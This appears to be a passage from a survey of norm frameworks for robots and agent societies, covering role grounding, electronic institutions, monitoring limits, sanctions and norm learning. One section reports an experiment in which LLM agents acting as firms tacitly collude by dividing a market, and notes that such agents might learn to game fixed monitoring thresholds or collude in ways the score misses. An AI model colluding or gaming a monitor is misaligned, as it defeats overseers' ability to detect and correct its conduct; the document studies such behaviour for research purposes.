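The paper's main worked example is a trading institution whose norms require exactly one buyer and one seller. Of its nine other norms, four "must" norms require the buyer to pay and receive goods, and the seller to receive payment and give goods. Four "use" norms require the right object for each of these actions, and one "before" norm requires the buyer to pay before receiving the goods.

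The domain contains a small humanoid robot called Nao, a wheeled robot called a Turtlebot and a person called Sally. In the grounding, Nao is the buyer, Sally is the seller, cash is the payment and a battery is the goods. Giving counts as paying when the buyer does it and as handing over goods when the seller does it. Taking counts as receiving goods when the buyer does it and as receiving payment when the seller does it.

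The grounding is admissible because the list of affordances includes Nao giving cash and taking a battery, and Sally taking cash and giving a battery. The Turtlebot could not be the buyer, since the list contains nothing that it can give or take.

Tomic and colleagues then test two stories that differ only at the last of four moments:

| Moment | Nao | Sally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does nothing | Does nothing |
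| 2 | Gives cash | Does nothing |
| 3 | Gives cash | Takes cash |
| 4, first story | Takes the battery | Gives the battery |
| 4, second story | Takes cash | Gives cash |

The program checks the norms against each story:

| Norms | First story | Second story |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four actions must happen | Kept | Kept |
| Paying and receiving payment use cash | Kept | Kept |
| Giving and receiving goods use the battery | Kept | Broken |
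| Paying comes before receiving goods | Kept: paying ends at moment 3, receiving starts at 4 | Kept |

The first story is a sale. In the second, Sally hands the cash back. This counts as giving goods because she is the seller and giving is the behaviour for that action. Cash is not a battery, so the trajectory fails. All four "must" norms still hold because their formula does not include the object.

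Tomic and colleagues point out that Sally's norm fails. By the same definitions, Nao's norm also fails, because the robot "received goods" that were not the battery, even though it only took what Sally offered. A program that only checks adherence can report which norms a trajectory breaks, but it can't determine who is to blame.

This grounding would also reject many ordinary sales. If Sally gave Nao the battery and then some change, the change would count as goods, and the sale would fail as it did in the second story. The designer could fix this by adding a separate behaviour for giving change. Such mistakes are easy to make when writing the formulas, so it would be sensible to test a new grounding on several afternoons of ordinary activity before using it to judge anyone.

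### A child replaces a robot

Tomic and colleagues also used the framework to run a children's game in a laboratory home. A runner has to visit each letter marked on the floor and say a word that begins with it before moving on, while a catcher follows. The runner loses if the catcher arrives too soon, and wins by visiting every letter.

The institution has two roles (Runner and Catcher), three actions (Catch, Navigate and SayWord) and one kind of object (Letter). In the first grounding, a Turtlebot was the runner and another robot, an mbot, was the catcher. The mbot could not drive to a chosen letter, but it could follow a signal in the floor that led to an electronic tag reader carried underneath the Turtlebot. An existing planner, which arranges the values of state variables along a timeline, produced a plan using the norms as constraints, and the robots carried it out.

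Tomic and colleagues then changed one entry in the role grounding, from (Runner, Turtlebot) to (Runner, Maja), so that a child played against the mbot. The norms, actions and letters stayed the same. The child also had to wear a shoe with a reader in it so that the mbot could find her.

The game shows that one set of norms can work with different players and that a standard planner can use the norms to direct real robots. The paper does not report how many games were played, how often plans succeeded or how long planning took. It also does not compare the institution with a program written for this one game, so it is unclear how much work the framework saves. The planner could command the mbot but not the child, and a separate test would be needed to find out whether children keep the rules or notice when the robot breaks them.

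The printed definitions also do not quite fit the game. The formula for "must" leaves out the object, so a runner could satisfy it by saying a single word at a single letter. A designer who wanted all the letters visited would have to make each letter a separate object and add a norm for each that also requires the runner to use that letter. The affordance list has an entry saying that the mbot can follow the floor's signal, but the definition of admissibility requires one saying that it can follow the runner. The formal notation makes these errors easy to find, and repairing them is simple.

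### What a program could be asked to work out

The framework defines several problems, depending on which parts a program already has and which it must find.

| Problem | What the program has to find | What the 2018 framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Whether a recorded trajectory adheres | A reduction to constraint satisfaction and the trading example |
| Planning with a fixed grounding | A trajectory that adheres | The letter game |
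| Planning with an open grounding | A trajectory, and who and what should take part in it | A definition |
| Grounding | An admissible assignment of agents, behaviours and things | A definition, and an algorithm that checks a proposed assignment |
| Recognition | Who is playing which role in an observed trajectory | A definition |
| Relational learning | What a norm means, from trajectories | A definition |
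| Institution learning or recognition | Which institution is under way, and its grounding | A definition |

Finding a grounding may be manageable in a small library. If the behaviours and objects are already fixed, and each of five agents can take one of two roles or none, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible role assignments, and a program could check them all.

Recognising a person's role is harder, and it matters more for a robot that meets strangers. A person standing behind the counter is probably a librarian, but could be a student who went there to borrow a pen. The robot may be unable to tell the two apart by their behaviour for several minutes.

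### Two roles or two institutions

The rule that each agent can have only one role does not suit a library where students work at the desk and also borrow books. Later versions of the framework drop this rule by making the role grounding a relation, which can pair the same agent with several roles.

Removing the rule can cause a new problem. If Nao runs the shop and also needs a battery, it is both buyer and seller. Every time it gives anything, it is both paying, which has to use cash, and giving goods, which has to use the battery. It must give something at least once, so no trajectory can adhere. A designer who notices the clash can solve it by defining separate behaviours for handing over money and goods.

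In an experiment in *An Institutional Approach to Normative Distributed Robotics* (Roelofsen, 2020), one worker filled two leader positions by carrying two tracked markers. The grounding listed the markers, not the worker, as the leaders. This was enough for robots that only needed a destination, but it would not work for a role with duties, because a marker cannot have obligations.

The framework also deals with only one institution at a time. Tomic and colleagues left to later work cases where several apply at once, such as a child playing the letter game at school who must also obey the school's rules. *Towards Institutions for Mixed Human-Robot Societies* (Tomic, Wasik and colleagues, 2018) used two institutions one after the other. In a simulation, robots guided visitors to a large room under a Guidance institution and then explained the objects there under a Tutoring institution. The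 researchers repeated the simulation with different robots and objects but kept the same norms.

Roelofsen showed that two institutions can share a domain. In some experiments, robots in a test area followed an institution for moving among people. In others, they followed one for following a worker. Here too, one institution replaced the other. The robots and the room stayed the same, and only the grounding needed adjustment.

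In real places, people usually have to follow several kinds of norms at once. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) acknowledge in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* that a customer in a shop should pay for the goods and also avoid bumping into people or making too much noise. They suggest arranging institutions in a hierarchy, so that a robot at a petrol station could work out that it has to pay because a petrol station is a kind of shop.

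The simplest way to combine two institutions would be to require a trajectory to adhere to both, but this fails when they conflict. If the loan institution requires the robot to read out the return date and the reading room requires silence, no trajectory adheres to both, and a program that outputs only yes or no gives the robot no basis for choosing which norm to breach. The designer would have to add a ranking of norms, as in other methods for resolving conflicts.

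### From "a comfortable distance" to metres

Several of Tomic's later collaborators came from institutional robotics, an approach that Silva and Lima introduced in 2007. It uses institutions to coordinate groups of robots and help them fit into human society. Tomic and colleagues note that the approach deals with many people and many robots at once, while most research on human-robot interaction deals with close contact between a few. *An Institutional Robotics Approach to the Design of Socially Aware Multi-Robot Behaviors* (Wasik, Martinoli and Lima, 2017) describes institutions as rules that a designer can replace without changing a robot's core code.

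Silva, Lima, Pereira and Martinoli had already built institutions for robots as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to show which steps are active. One institution was just a 180-degree turn. Each institution also had conditions for starting and stopping, and specified whether it could run alongside other behaviours. Every robot carried the same controller, which combined institutions with individual behaviours.

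Roelofsen, who previously published as Wasik, argues that these diagrams would quickly become too complicated for groups of robots in continuous motion. The diagrams also coordinated robots with one another, so nobody needed to write the norms in human language. Tomic's framework does have readable norms, but Roelofsen finds its formulas too simple for continuous movement. A norm such as "Keep a comfortable distance" has no obvious moment at which a robot performs it, and controlling the robot's motors requires a numerical value.

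Wasik, Tomic and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Norm Realization in Institutions Mediating Human-Robot Societies*, add a step called norm realization, which turns such a phrase into settings for a robot's behaviour. In their experiment a leader robot guided visitors along a corridor while a follower robot moved behind them. The norm that the follower should keep a comfortable distance went through five rules:

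1. Check whether the norm applies. It does if the visitors are following the leader and the system knows where they are.
2. Choose which setting to change, here the strength of a calculated push away from people.
3. Look up the value. For adults the push begins at 1.6 metres, and for children at 2.2 metres.
4. Run the behaviour with that value.
5. Measure whether the robot stayed at least 1.6 metres away.

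The designer can set the distances for one person or a type of person without rewriting the norm. The values in the experiment came from earlier simulations based on a model of pedestrian movement.

Wasik and colleagues ran 20 tours with two visitors each. On average, the follower robot kept the required distance from the visitors. It did much worse at holding its place in the formation, where the norm allowed an error of at most 0.65 metres. It stayed within that limit for about five seconds of a walk that lasted around 24 seconds, and then the error rose to about 1.5 metres. Judging from the logs, the robot apparently could not keep up because a safety limit capped its speed at one metre per second.

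The 40 visitors rated the follower as less understandable and less natural than the other two robots, although it was the only one that explicitly followed social norms. They did not notice that it was following norms. Explaining the robots' behaviour to half of the visitors beforehand made no significant difference.

The follower had a less obvious job than the leader or the talking robot that explained the exhibits, and nobody rated the same follower without the norms, so the ratings do not show that the norms made it worse. But the ratings are a good reason to distrust a formal check on its own, since a robot can keep its measured distance and still leave people wondering why it is there.

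In ten more tours, a single visitor stopped walking for about five seconds. When the visitor was more than 3.2 metres behind the leader, different norms came into force. The leader stopped, and the follower moved closer, towards a distance of one metre, to encourage the visitor to catch up. Once the visitor caught up, both robots returned to their earlier settings.

Roelofsen's version of the framework allows this kind of switch. An institution contains conditions and knowledge as well as norms, roles and actions. Conditions determine when a norm applies, and knowledge contains values such as the maximum permitted speed. In the library, exam week could be a condition, and the loudest permitted beep could be part of the knowledge.

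Roelofsen tested the approach on three robots that followed a worker either by flocking, where they stayed near one another without fixed places, or in a formation, where each robot had its own place. A run failed if any robot stopped following and did not recover.

| Method | Successful runs without norms | Successful runs with norms |
|---|---|---|
| Flocking | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Formation | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

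The result for flocking is encouraging, but one extra successful run in formation is not enough to support a conclusion. In formation, the norms also increased the time the robots spent inside the leader's personal distance of 0.8 metres, from about 5 per cent to over 30 per cent. With a version that adjusted its settings during the run, the figure was over 40 per cent. The norms that kept the group together strengthened each robot's link to the leader, which drew the robots closer. The robots measured this distance from the worker's markers, so the figures reflect their distance from what they identified as the leader.

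### After a violation

In the original framework, a trajectory either adheres or does not. Handing over a battery one second early counts the same as stealing it, and the robot gets no guidance about what to do next.

In the 2019 work by Tomic and colleagues, a program marks each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral and updates this state as events happen. The norm "pay before leaving" starts as neutral and becomes violated as soon as a customer leaves without paying. This also closes the gap in the earlier formula for "before".

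Tomic and colleagues used these states to train a simulated robot, Robby, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. Robby had to pick up a battery in a shop and take it to the cash register. It received a reward of 1 for a trajectory that followed every norm, and a tiny penalty at each step to discourage unnecessary steps.

With 13 items on sale, ordinary learning succeeded in only one of ten attempts. Tomic and colleagues then described the world to the program in the institution's terms. The program received details only about whatever counted as goods or as the place to pay, instead of full details about the battery, the drill and everything else. This reduced the input from 162 numbers to 39, and nearly all the attempts succeeded.

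Robby could also use what it had learned with a new grounding. When the drill became the goods, Robby bought it without further training. Tomic and colleagues then grounded the same institution in a factory yard, where another robot had to lift a box from a conveyor belt and take it to a hatch. Lifting the box counted as getting the goods, and leaving it at the hatch counted as paying. This robot succeeded in most attempts with the policy learned in the shop, while training from scratch achieved almost nothing in four million steps. More training in the yard did not improve the transferred policy, and its rewards began to fall.

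These results support separating norms from the things they apply to, since the separation made both learning and transfer easier. They come entirely from simulation, where picking up an item or paying took a single step. The designer also supplied the meaning of every norm, so the robot only had to learn how to comply. It did not face the relational learning problem in the original framework, which is to work out what "pay" means from other customers' behaviour.

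In a harder version, Robby also had to leave through the door after paying, and received part of the reward for each norm it fulfilled. Tomic and colleagues found that restarting the attempt as soon as Robby violated a norm worked slightly better than withholding these partial rewards for the rest of the attempt.

Restarting is a good way to train a robot to avoid violations, but it doesn't prepare the robot to deal with one. Robby never experiences what happens after it breaks a norm, so it cannot learn to go back and pay. A robot in a real shop cannot restart after a violation, and it will probably still owe someone money.

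Roelofsen's framework does not cover penalties either, since it adapts Ostrom's format for rules but leaves out the "or else" part. A designer can use these frameworks to detect that a student has kept a room too long, but must still decide who tells the student to leave and what happens if the student refuses.

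## Running the institution through admission, monitoring and sanctions

The software that runs an institution has to admit members, give them roles, record what they do, detect violations and deal with them, such as when a student keeps a room too long. In the early 2000s, researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona built tools that do much of this for electronic institutions.

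### Specifying an electronic institution

The designer draws the institution in a graphical editor called ISLANDER. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, describe what the drawing contains.

A scene is a conversation with a fixed protocol. The designer draws it as a graph whose nodes are stages and whose arrows are labelled with message templates or time limits. A booking scene might move from "open" to "requested" when a student asks for a room, and to "booked" when the booking agent accepts. If the agent doesn't answer within a minute, a time limit returns the scene to "open". An arrow can also have a constraint, for example that the student must not already have a room that day. For each role, the designer sets a minimum and maximum number of participants and the stages at which they may enter or leave.

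Transitions connect the scenes into a network, the performative structure, which determines where a member in each role may go next. At an "or" transition members choose which scene to enter, and at an "and" transition they wait for one another. Members can also change roles between scenes. In Esteva and colleagues' example of an auction market, traders meet in one scene and become buyers or sellers when they move to a trading room. Each group of traders gets its own copy of the trading room, so several auctions can run at once.

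Some duties outlast the scene that created them. A simplified rule for the auction, with an invented payment scene, would be:

done(trading, accept offer) ∧ ¬done(payment, pay) → obliged to pay

*Modeling Agent Institutions*, by Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, lists the checks that ISLANDER can run before anyone joins an institution. ISLANDER checks that every role and term has a definition, that members can enter and leave each scene and reach every stage of it, and that members who take on an obligation can reach the scene where they have to fulfil it. The last check would catch a library design in which borrowers had to pay their fines in a scene that only staff could enter.

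### From a request to an accepted act

AMELI is the program that runs the institution. It reads the file that ISLANDER produces, so a designer can change the rules by loading a new file. Participants never contact one another directly. Each has a governor, a program that passes messages between the participant and the institution. AMELI also has an institution manager, a scene manager for each running scene and a transition manager for each transition.

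A booking would go through these steps:

1. The institution manager admits the student's agent, with one or more roles, to the initial scene.
2. The agent asks its governor to move it to the booking scene. The transition manager checks that a borrower may go there, and the scene manager lets the agent in at the next stage where borrowers can enter.
3. The agent asks its governor to send a request for room 4.
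4. The governor forwards the request to the scene manager, which compares it with the arrows leaving the current stage and checks any constraints.
5. If the request is valid, the scene manager moves the scene to its next stage and sends the request to the booking agent's governor. Otherwise the student's governor reports the failure.

In a sample run of the auction, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid for 0 units at 18 euros. This broke a constraint, so the scene manager rejected the bid, and BIGWire's governor told BIGWire about the rejection.

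The governor also keeps track of what its member owes. It splits each norm into two rules, one that adds an obligation when something triggers it and one that removes the obligation when the member fulfils it. The governor can tell a member that a payment is outstanding, but none of the operations that Esteva and colleagues list for AMELI punishes a member who never pays. A designer could keep the member's agent out of every other scene until it pays, but the student it represents could still leave the building.

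### Teams and missions in MOISE and OperA

An electronic institution controls a conversation, whereas the MOISE+ model describes a team with a shared goal. Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2005), in *S-Moise+*, present software for running such teams and illustrate it with football. The designer specifies three things:

- **Structure:** the roles and groups. A defence needs exactly one goalkeeper and three backs.
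- **Function:** how the team reaches its goals. A plan for scoring divides into smaller goals, and a mission is a set of these that one player takes on.
- **Duties:** which roles may or must take on which missions.

A manager program records the state of the team and rejects changes that break the specification. When an agent asks for a role, the manager checks that the group has that role, that a place is free, and that the role is compatible with any others the agent holds. It also notifies players when they can start pursuing a goal, so a midfielder moves forward only after a teammate has the ball.

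The manager program can't force players to carry out their duties. In the example, a midfielder called Lucio must commit to a mission once his team starts an attack. The program can detect that he hasn't, but it waits for him to commit. It doesn't enforce authority either, so it does nothing if a player ignores the captain.

The manager also relies on players to report their own success. Hübner and colleagues list only one condition for marking a goal as satisfied, which is that the agent is committed to a mission containing that goal. Under this rule, a shelving robot could report that it had emptied the trolley when half the books were still on it. *Organisational Programming* (Hübner, 2009) describes later infrastructure that uses both regimentation and enforcement.

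OperA comes from Virginia Dignum's 2004 dissertation. Fornara and colleagues describe its successor, OMNI, which combines OperA with another framework. OMNI organises activities into scenes built around a collective goal, and norms regulate what members may do there. The designer describes the institution at three levels: a general description, an operational version and an implementation. For the library, these might be "fair access to rooms", "nobody keeps a room for over three hours while others are waiting", and a check in the booking program.

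| | Can members break norms? | Can people take part? | Are objects modelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic institutions | Not the rules built into scenes; designers can add norms that members can break | Yes, and one tool generates a web page for them | Only as words in messages |
| S-Moise+ (2005) | They can neglect missions, but cannot exceed limits on roles and groups | They would need a front end to the agents' programming interface | No |
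| OperA and OMNI | Yes, the model assumes that members may not comply | The model leaves members' decision-making to them | They have no component of their own |

AMELI does not represent objects, so in a library it can check that a borrower has sent the message "I have returned the book", but not that the book is on the desk. ANTE, a framework for electronic contracts that Fornara and colleagues also describe, gives trusted third parties the power to report events such as the book's return. In the library, a book scanner could do this. MANET, another framework in their comparison, includes physical spaces and the objects in them.

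### Choosing which acts to block

MANET distinguishes power from permission. If someone lacks the power to perform an act, the act has no effect. If they have the power but not permission, the act takes effect and counts as a violation. For example, nothing happens if a student tries to cancel her own fine. If a librarian cancels it as a favour, without permission, the student no longer owes the money, but the librarian has broken a rule. A program that treated both cases as errors would either block librarians who had good reasons to cancel a fine or keep billing the student for a fine she no longer owed.

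Electronic institutions can also combine the two approaches. In one version, a program checks each message against a separate list of norms before the scene manager sees it. The program rejects messages that break strict norms. If a message breaks another norm, the program lets it through and applies a corrective action. Designers can also leave the response to enforcement agents, who may decide not to punish a violation, though the institution still records it.

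*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a program could decide which acts to block. On a summer afternoon, the electricity grid offers to pay an office building to use 120 kW less power for two hours. The building's agent proposes to reduce the cooling. A checking program predicts that the top floor will reach 27.5 °C, give or take 1.2 degrees. Occupied rooms must never exceed 28 °C, and the upper end of the prediction is 28.7 °C, so the program rejects the proposal. The agent then proposes to cool the building beforehand and reduce the cooling by less. This lowers the upper end of the prediction to 27.9 °C, and the program approves the new proposal 47 seconds after the grid's request.

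The program blocks breaches of the temperature limit because the harm is immediate, falls on people who took no part in the deal, and is predictable within seconds. It does not block actions for their carbon emissions, because one afternoon's emissions are small and hard to forecast. The building settles emissions later from meter readings, and agents that repeatedly exceed their allowance face sanctions.

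Even after the program blocks a command, the rooms could still overheat if the prediction is wrong or the weather changes. Ghoroghi's design therefore also monitors the building afterwards and specifies a safe state for it to stay in after a refusal. A library robot needs a safe state too, because if it simply stopped when the program refused its next move, it could block a fire exit.

The thermometers will show a breach if the checker wrongly allows a command, but when it wrongly refuses one, nobody finds out what the command would have done. Fewer complaints about overheating could therefore mean that the checker is accurate or that it refuses too much.

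### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor can only judge what it observes. Suppose the library requires people who book a room to use it themselves, and its only sensor records when the door opens. One day, Ana opens the door at nine and leaves at noon. On another day, she opens it at nine and hands the room to Ben, who leaves at noon. The log is the same on both days, so any program that uses only the log must give the same verdict. It will either miss the violation or wrongly flag Ana on the day she kept the rule. A camera would distinguish the two cases, but it would also record everyone else.

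*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) measures what happens as evidence gets worse. In its simulated mining settlement, saboteurs cut supports at night, and the mine collapses days later. A program acting as a tribunal then decides whether the cause was sabotage or neglect. It checks for tool marks and can also consult the inhabitants' beliefs, for example about who maintained the supports. Nobody sees the saboteurs, so none of these beliefs come from eyewitnesses.

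Marsden and colleagues varied how many tool marks the tribunal could read. Each cell shows the correct, unexplained and false verdicts out of 102 cases of real sabotage:

| Tool marks readable | With beliefs | Without beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70 / 28 / 4 | 75 / 27 / 0 |
| Half | 35 / 37 / 30 | 39 / 63 / 0 |
| None | 0 / 42 / 60 | 0 / 102 / 0 |

As the marks disappeared, the tribunal without beliefs left more cases unexplained, while the tribunal with beliefs blamed innocent people more often. The harm came from beliefs that were only background suspicions, and a monitor can still benefit from what people say. When Marsden and colleagues gave the tribunal a truthful eyewitness, it correctly named 16 more saboteurs in 107 cases and never named the wrong person on a witness's word.

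Administrators could easily overlook such a failure. In another test, Marsden and colleagues removed information about how recently a warning had appeared. The tribunal mistook new damage for old and didn't examine it closely. False verdicts rose from 4 to 39 out of 102. But the tribunal reached as many verdicts as before and left the same number of cases unexplained, so a library that monitored only how many cases its software closed would miss the errors.

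### Sanctions in a simulated market

*Institutional AI*, the market experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues published in January 2026, tested whether sanctions would restrain LLM agents. Two firms make the same two products. Each round, they choose how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. Each firm sees up to 30 rounds of past quantities, prices and profits and keeps notes for itself. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they can collude by each leaving one product to the other.

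The experiment copies a market from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can each make two products. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm can make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are the reverse. From these figures, we can calculate that competing firms would make about 47 and 27 units of each product and sell them at about 63. If they divided the market so that each sold only the product it makes at lower cost, each would make 60 units and charge 70, and its profit would rise from about 1,444 to 1,800 a round.

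Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes:

- **Ungoverned:** the firms simply try to maximise profit.
- **Constitutional:** their prompts also prohibit collusion, market division and restricting output, and warn that somebody may be monitoring them.
- **Institutional:** a program looks for signs of collusion in the public figures, and another program applies sanctions from a published list.

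The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, giving six pairings. Each pairing was run 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

In the institutional regime, a firm starts in good standing and can receive a warning, then fines, then a suspension during which it produces nothing. Each fine is 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote the norms in ABDICO and linked each "or else" clause to a step in this sequence.

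Firms can also recover from sanctions. Warnings and suspensions expire, and a fined firm can regain good standing by behaving well. Two good rounds in a row earn it a credit that lowers its fine by one level. It can hold up to three credits, which lapse over time, but it gets no relief while either market remains too concentrated. Every round, both firms receive a notice with their current status and advice on how to improve it.

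The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with a competitive market.

| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

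The mean tier was lowest under the institutional regime in all six pairings:

| Pairing | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast with itself | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini with itself | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
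| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

The written prohibition had no reliable effect. It seems to have reduced collusion when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the prohibition than without it.

The institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs. It also turned down 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not colluded for enough consecutive rounds. Firms earned only 30 credits and used 24 of them. The institution would have imposed few fines if the threat of them had fully deterred the firms, so it seems that many firms either changed course only after the institution had acted against them or continued to set off the monitor.

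The large difference between regimes is good evidence that the institutional regime as a whole worked on these models. It is weaker evidence that the fines worked, because the regime also gave firms regular feedback and specific advice to make both products. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

The score also misses one kind of collusion. If each firm makes 30 units of each product, then by the figures above the price is 70 and each firm earns 1,500 a round, more than it would by competing. But neither firm specialises or dominates, so the run scores 0. Profits did fall under the institutional regime, which is some evidence against such collusion, but fines account for an unknown part of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

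### How large a sanction has to be

The theory behind the experiment is that a selfish firm will not collude if the sanction it expects is at least as large as its gain:

pS ≥ Δπ

Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the expected cost of that sanction. If colluding earns an extra 120 and the probability is 0.3, the sanction has to cost at least 120 / 0.3 = 400.

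However, the paper defines the profit per round and the probability of getting caught per "monitoring window", whose length it doesn't give. Suppose the window lasts five rounds and the chance of getting caught during it is 0.3. A firm that colludes throughout gains 5 × 120 = 600, so the sanction has to be 600 / 0.3 = 2,000 to offset the gain. A sanction of 400 would cost the firm only 120 on average, a fifth of what it gained.

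The required sanction is slightly lower if getting caught ends the collusion immediately, because the firm then loses the profit from the remaining rounds. If the chance of detection is the same in every round, it is about 7 per cent a round, and the sanction has to be about 1,740. The original answer of 400 is correct only if the firm has a 0.3 chance of a sanction in each round.

In the experiment, dividing the market earns a firm about 356 extra a round, and the three levels of fine would take 630, 1,350 and 1,800 of its profit of 1,800. Under the per-round version, counting only fines, the chance of a fine in each round would have to be at least 56 per cent at the lowest level, 26 per cent at the middle level and 20 per cent at the highest to make collusion unprofitable. Collusion also pays in the early rounds because the first sanction is a warning, which costs the firm nothing. In runs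 where the institution acted, its first action took effect at about round five on average.

A designer who can't improve detection could raise the sanction instead, but this can discourage participation. Fornara and colleagues note that higher sanctions in ANTE make contracts riskier, so the designers tried to deter violations without putting agents off making contracts. Students who faced a huge fine for overstaying in a study room might stop booking one, especially if they didn't trust the door sensor.

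### Replacing the members

Fines work only if members respond to them, and a new model may respond differently. Marsden and colleagues tested guarantees that do not depend on members' motives. In their settlement, a program compares every attempted act with the actual state of the simulated world, then either accepts it into a permanent record or refuses it and gives a reason. They checked five guarantees:

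- There is only one accepted history.
- Every invalid act gets a refusal with a reason.
- Members can recover their duties from the record.
- Nobody gets the same piece of work accepted twice.
- The institution never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

The usual inhabitants were scripted programs. Marsden and colleagues disabled parts of them, shut them down mid-task, fed them false information, and replaced them all with the language model deepseek-v4-flash. All five guarantees held every time.

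The members' performance changed a great deal. The scripted inhabitants' accepted acts fell from about 17 to 6 a week without the component that filtered what they remembered. In one test, the scripted inhabitants tried about 40 times per run to use something that another member had reserved, while the language model tried between one and three times. The language model kept no memory of its own, but it could resume its duties from the institution's record after a shutdown.

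In the test with false information, inhabitants heard about a batch of goods that did not exist. Those that believed it made about 900 attempts per run to act on it, and the institution refused all 5,455 attempts. Inhabitants set to distrust the source made none. The record stayed correct in both cases, but a library robot that repeatedly tried to collect a non-existent book would still obstruct others.

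These results support keeping the final check outside the language model, but they come from one model in one simulated world, so they do not show that the guarantees hold for other models. All 2,581 of the model's claims to have completed a duty were true, so the check for false claims never had to reject one. Members also had no reason to look for a way round the rules, whereas a firm in the market experiment did.

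### Identity, records, appeals and an interface

In *The Challenge of Artificial Socio-Cognitive Systems*, Noriega, Padget and colleagues set out how the rules, the software and the world must match when people and programs take part together. Each member must keep the same identity while active and be entitled to make the commitments they make. The library therefore has to link each booking agent to the student it acts for. Otherwise, a student who had lost the right to book could return with a new agent, and nobody could collect a fine from the old agent.

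The record should let people reconstruct a decision. In Ghoroghi's building, it contains the signed requests, any consent, the version of the prediction model, the reasons for a refusal and the measured outcome. Nobody can alter past entries, and everyone bound by the rules can inspect them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also store a digital fingerprint of the rules with each action to show which version was in force. A library would have to limit access more than Ghoroghi does, because loan and room records reveal what people read and whom they meet.

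Appeals are necessary because most of the violations flagged by even a fairly accurate monitor can be false. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 bookings break a rule, and that the monitor detects nine of them but also flags 2 per cent of the others. It will flag about 20 bookings that broke no rule and only nine that did. A person should review these cases before anybody pays a penalty.

Ghoroghi proposes that people judge appeals using the checker's accuracy record as evidence. To assess a claim of wrongful refusal, they could rerun the request on a more detailed model under the actual conditions. The rules should also specify who pays compensation. Ghoroghi points out that money can make up for a wrongly refused booking, but someone in an overheated room suffers at once, so the main protection for occupants has to come before the harm occurs.

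People also need a way to tell the system what they are doing. According to Noriega and colleagues, only acts that pass through the system's own technology can have an effect in it. If a student leaves early and tells the porter that room 4 is free, the system still records her as being in the room. The porter needs a button to record that she has left, or the booking agent won't give the empty room to the next student.

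An AMELI governor can already tell its member which scenes are open to them, who else is present and what obligations they have. The notices in the market experiment add the member's standing and how to restore it. A student should be able to get the same information on her phone in a sentence or two, for example that her booking ended at three, that someone is waiting, and that she can avoid a fine by leaving within ten minutes. The message should also let her reply that the door is stuck.

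## Teaching norms by instruction and correction

The student who reads on her phone that someone is waiting for room 4 learns a norm as she breaks it. A new librarian usually learns earlier, because a colleague states the rules in the first week and corrects mistakes after that. A designer can plan similar teaching for a machine. The machine will not learn enough norms from everyday life alone. Malle and colleagues note that signs display few norms and that people may state them even more rarely.

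### Telling a program the rule

Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, describe a program that turns English sentences into formal norms. Suppose a librarian types "You should not eat in the reading room". The program goes through four steps:

1. A parser translates the sentence into logical statements and lists the possible meanings of each word.
2. Hand-written rules search these statements for a word of duty or frequency, a behaviour and, if there is one, a place. The rules expect a human action, so in "You can run in the park" they discard the sense in which water runs.
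3. The program fills in a norm frame, a record with slots for the context, the behaviour, its evaluation and its prevalence. Here the evaluation is "impermissible".
4. If the program already has a frame for eating in the reading room, it adds the sentence to that frame as evidence. Otherwise it stores the new frame.

The program records an action as obligatory when told that people "should" or "must" do it. It records an action as optional when told that people "can" or "may" do it, on the assumption that a speaker who meant "must" would have said so. "People often eat in the reading room" updates how common the action is without changing whether it is allowed, so the program can record that people often do something forbidden.

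The program combines sentences using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of adding up evidence that keeps ignorance separate from disagreement. Each sentence gives a weight of 0.9 to the status it states and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. To combine two bodies of evidence, the program multiplies every weight in one by every weight in the other, discards the products that contradict each other and rescales the rest:

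m(c) = (sum of m₁(a) × m₂(b) over all a and b that overlap in c) / (1 − K)

K is the sum of the discarded products. If a librarian forbids eating and a student types that it is allowed, the products are 0.81 for the contradiction, 0.09 for "forbidden", 0.09 for "optional" and 0.01 uncommitted. Discarding the 0.81 and dividing the others by 0.19 gives 0.47 for both "forbidden" and "optional".

The belief in a status is the weight that supports it, and its plausibility is 1 minus the weight against it. The program accepts a norm if the average of the two is at least 0.9. The formula gives these results for a ban on eating:

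| Sentences for and against the ban | Belief | Plausibility | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 for, 0 against | 0.90 | 1 | Yes |
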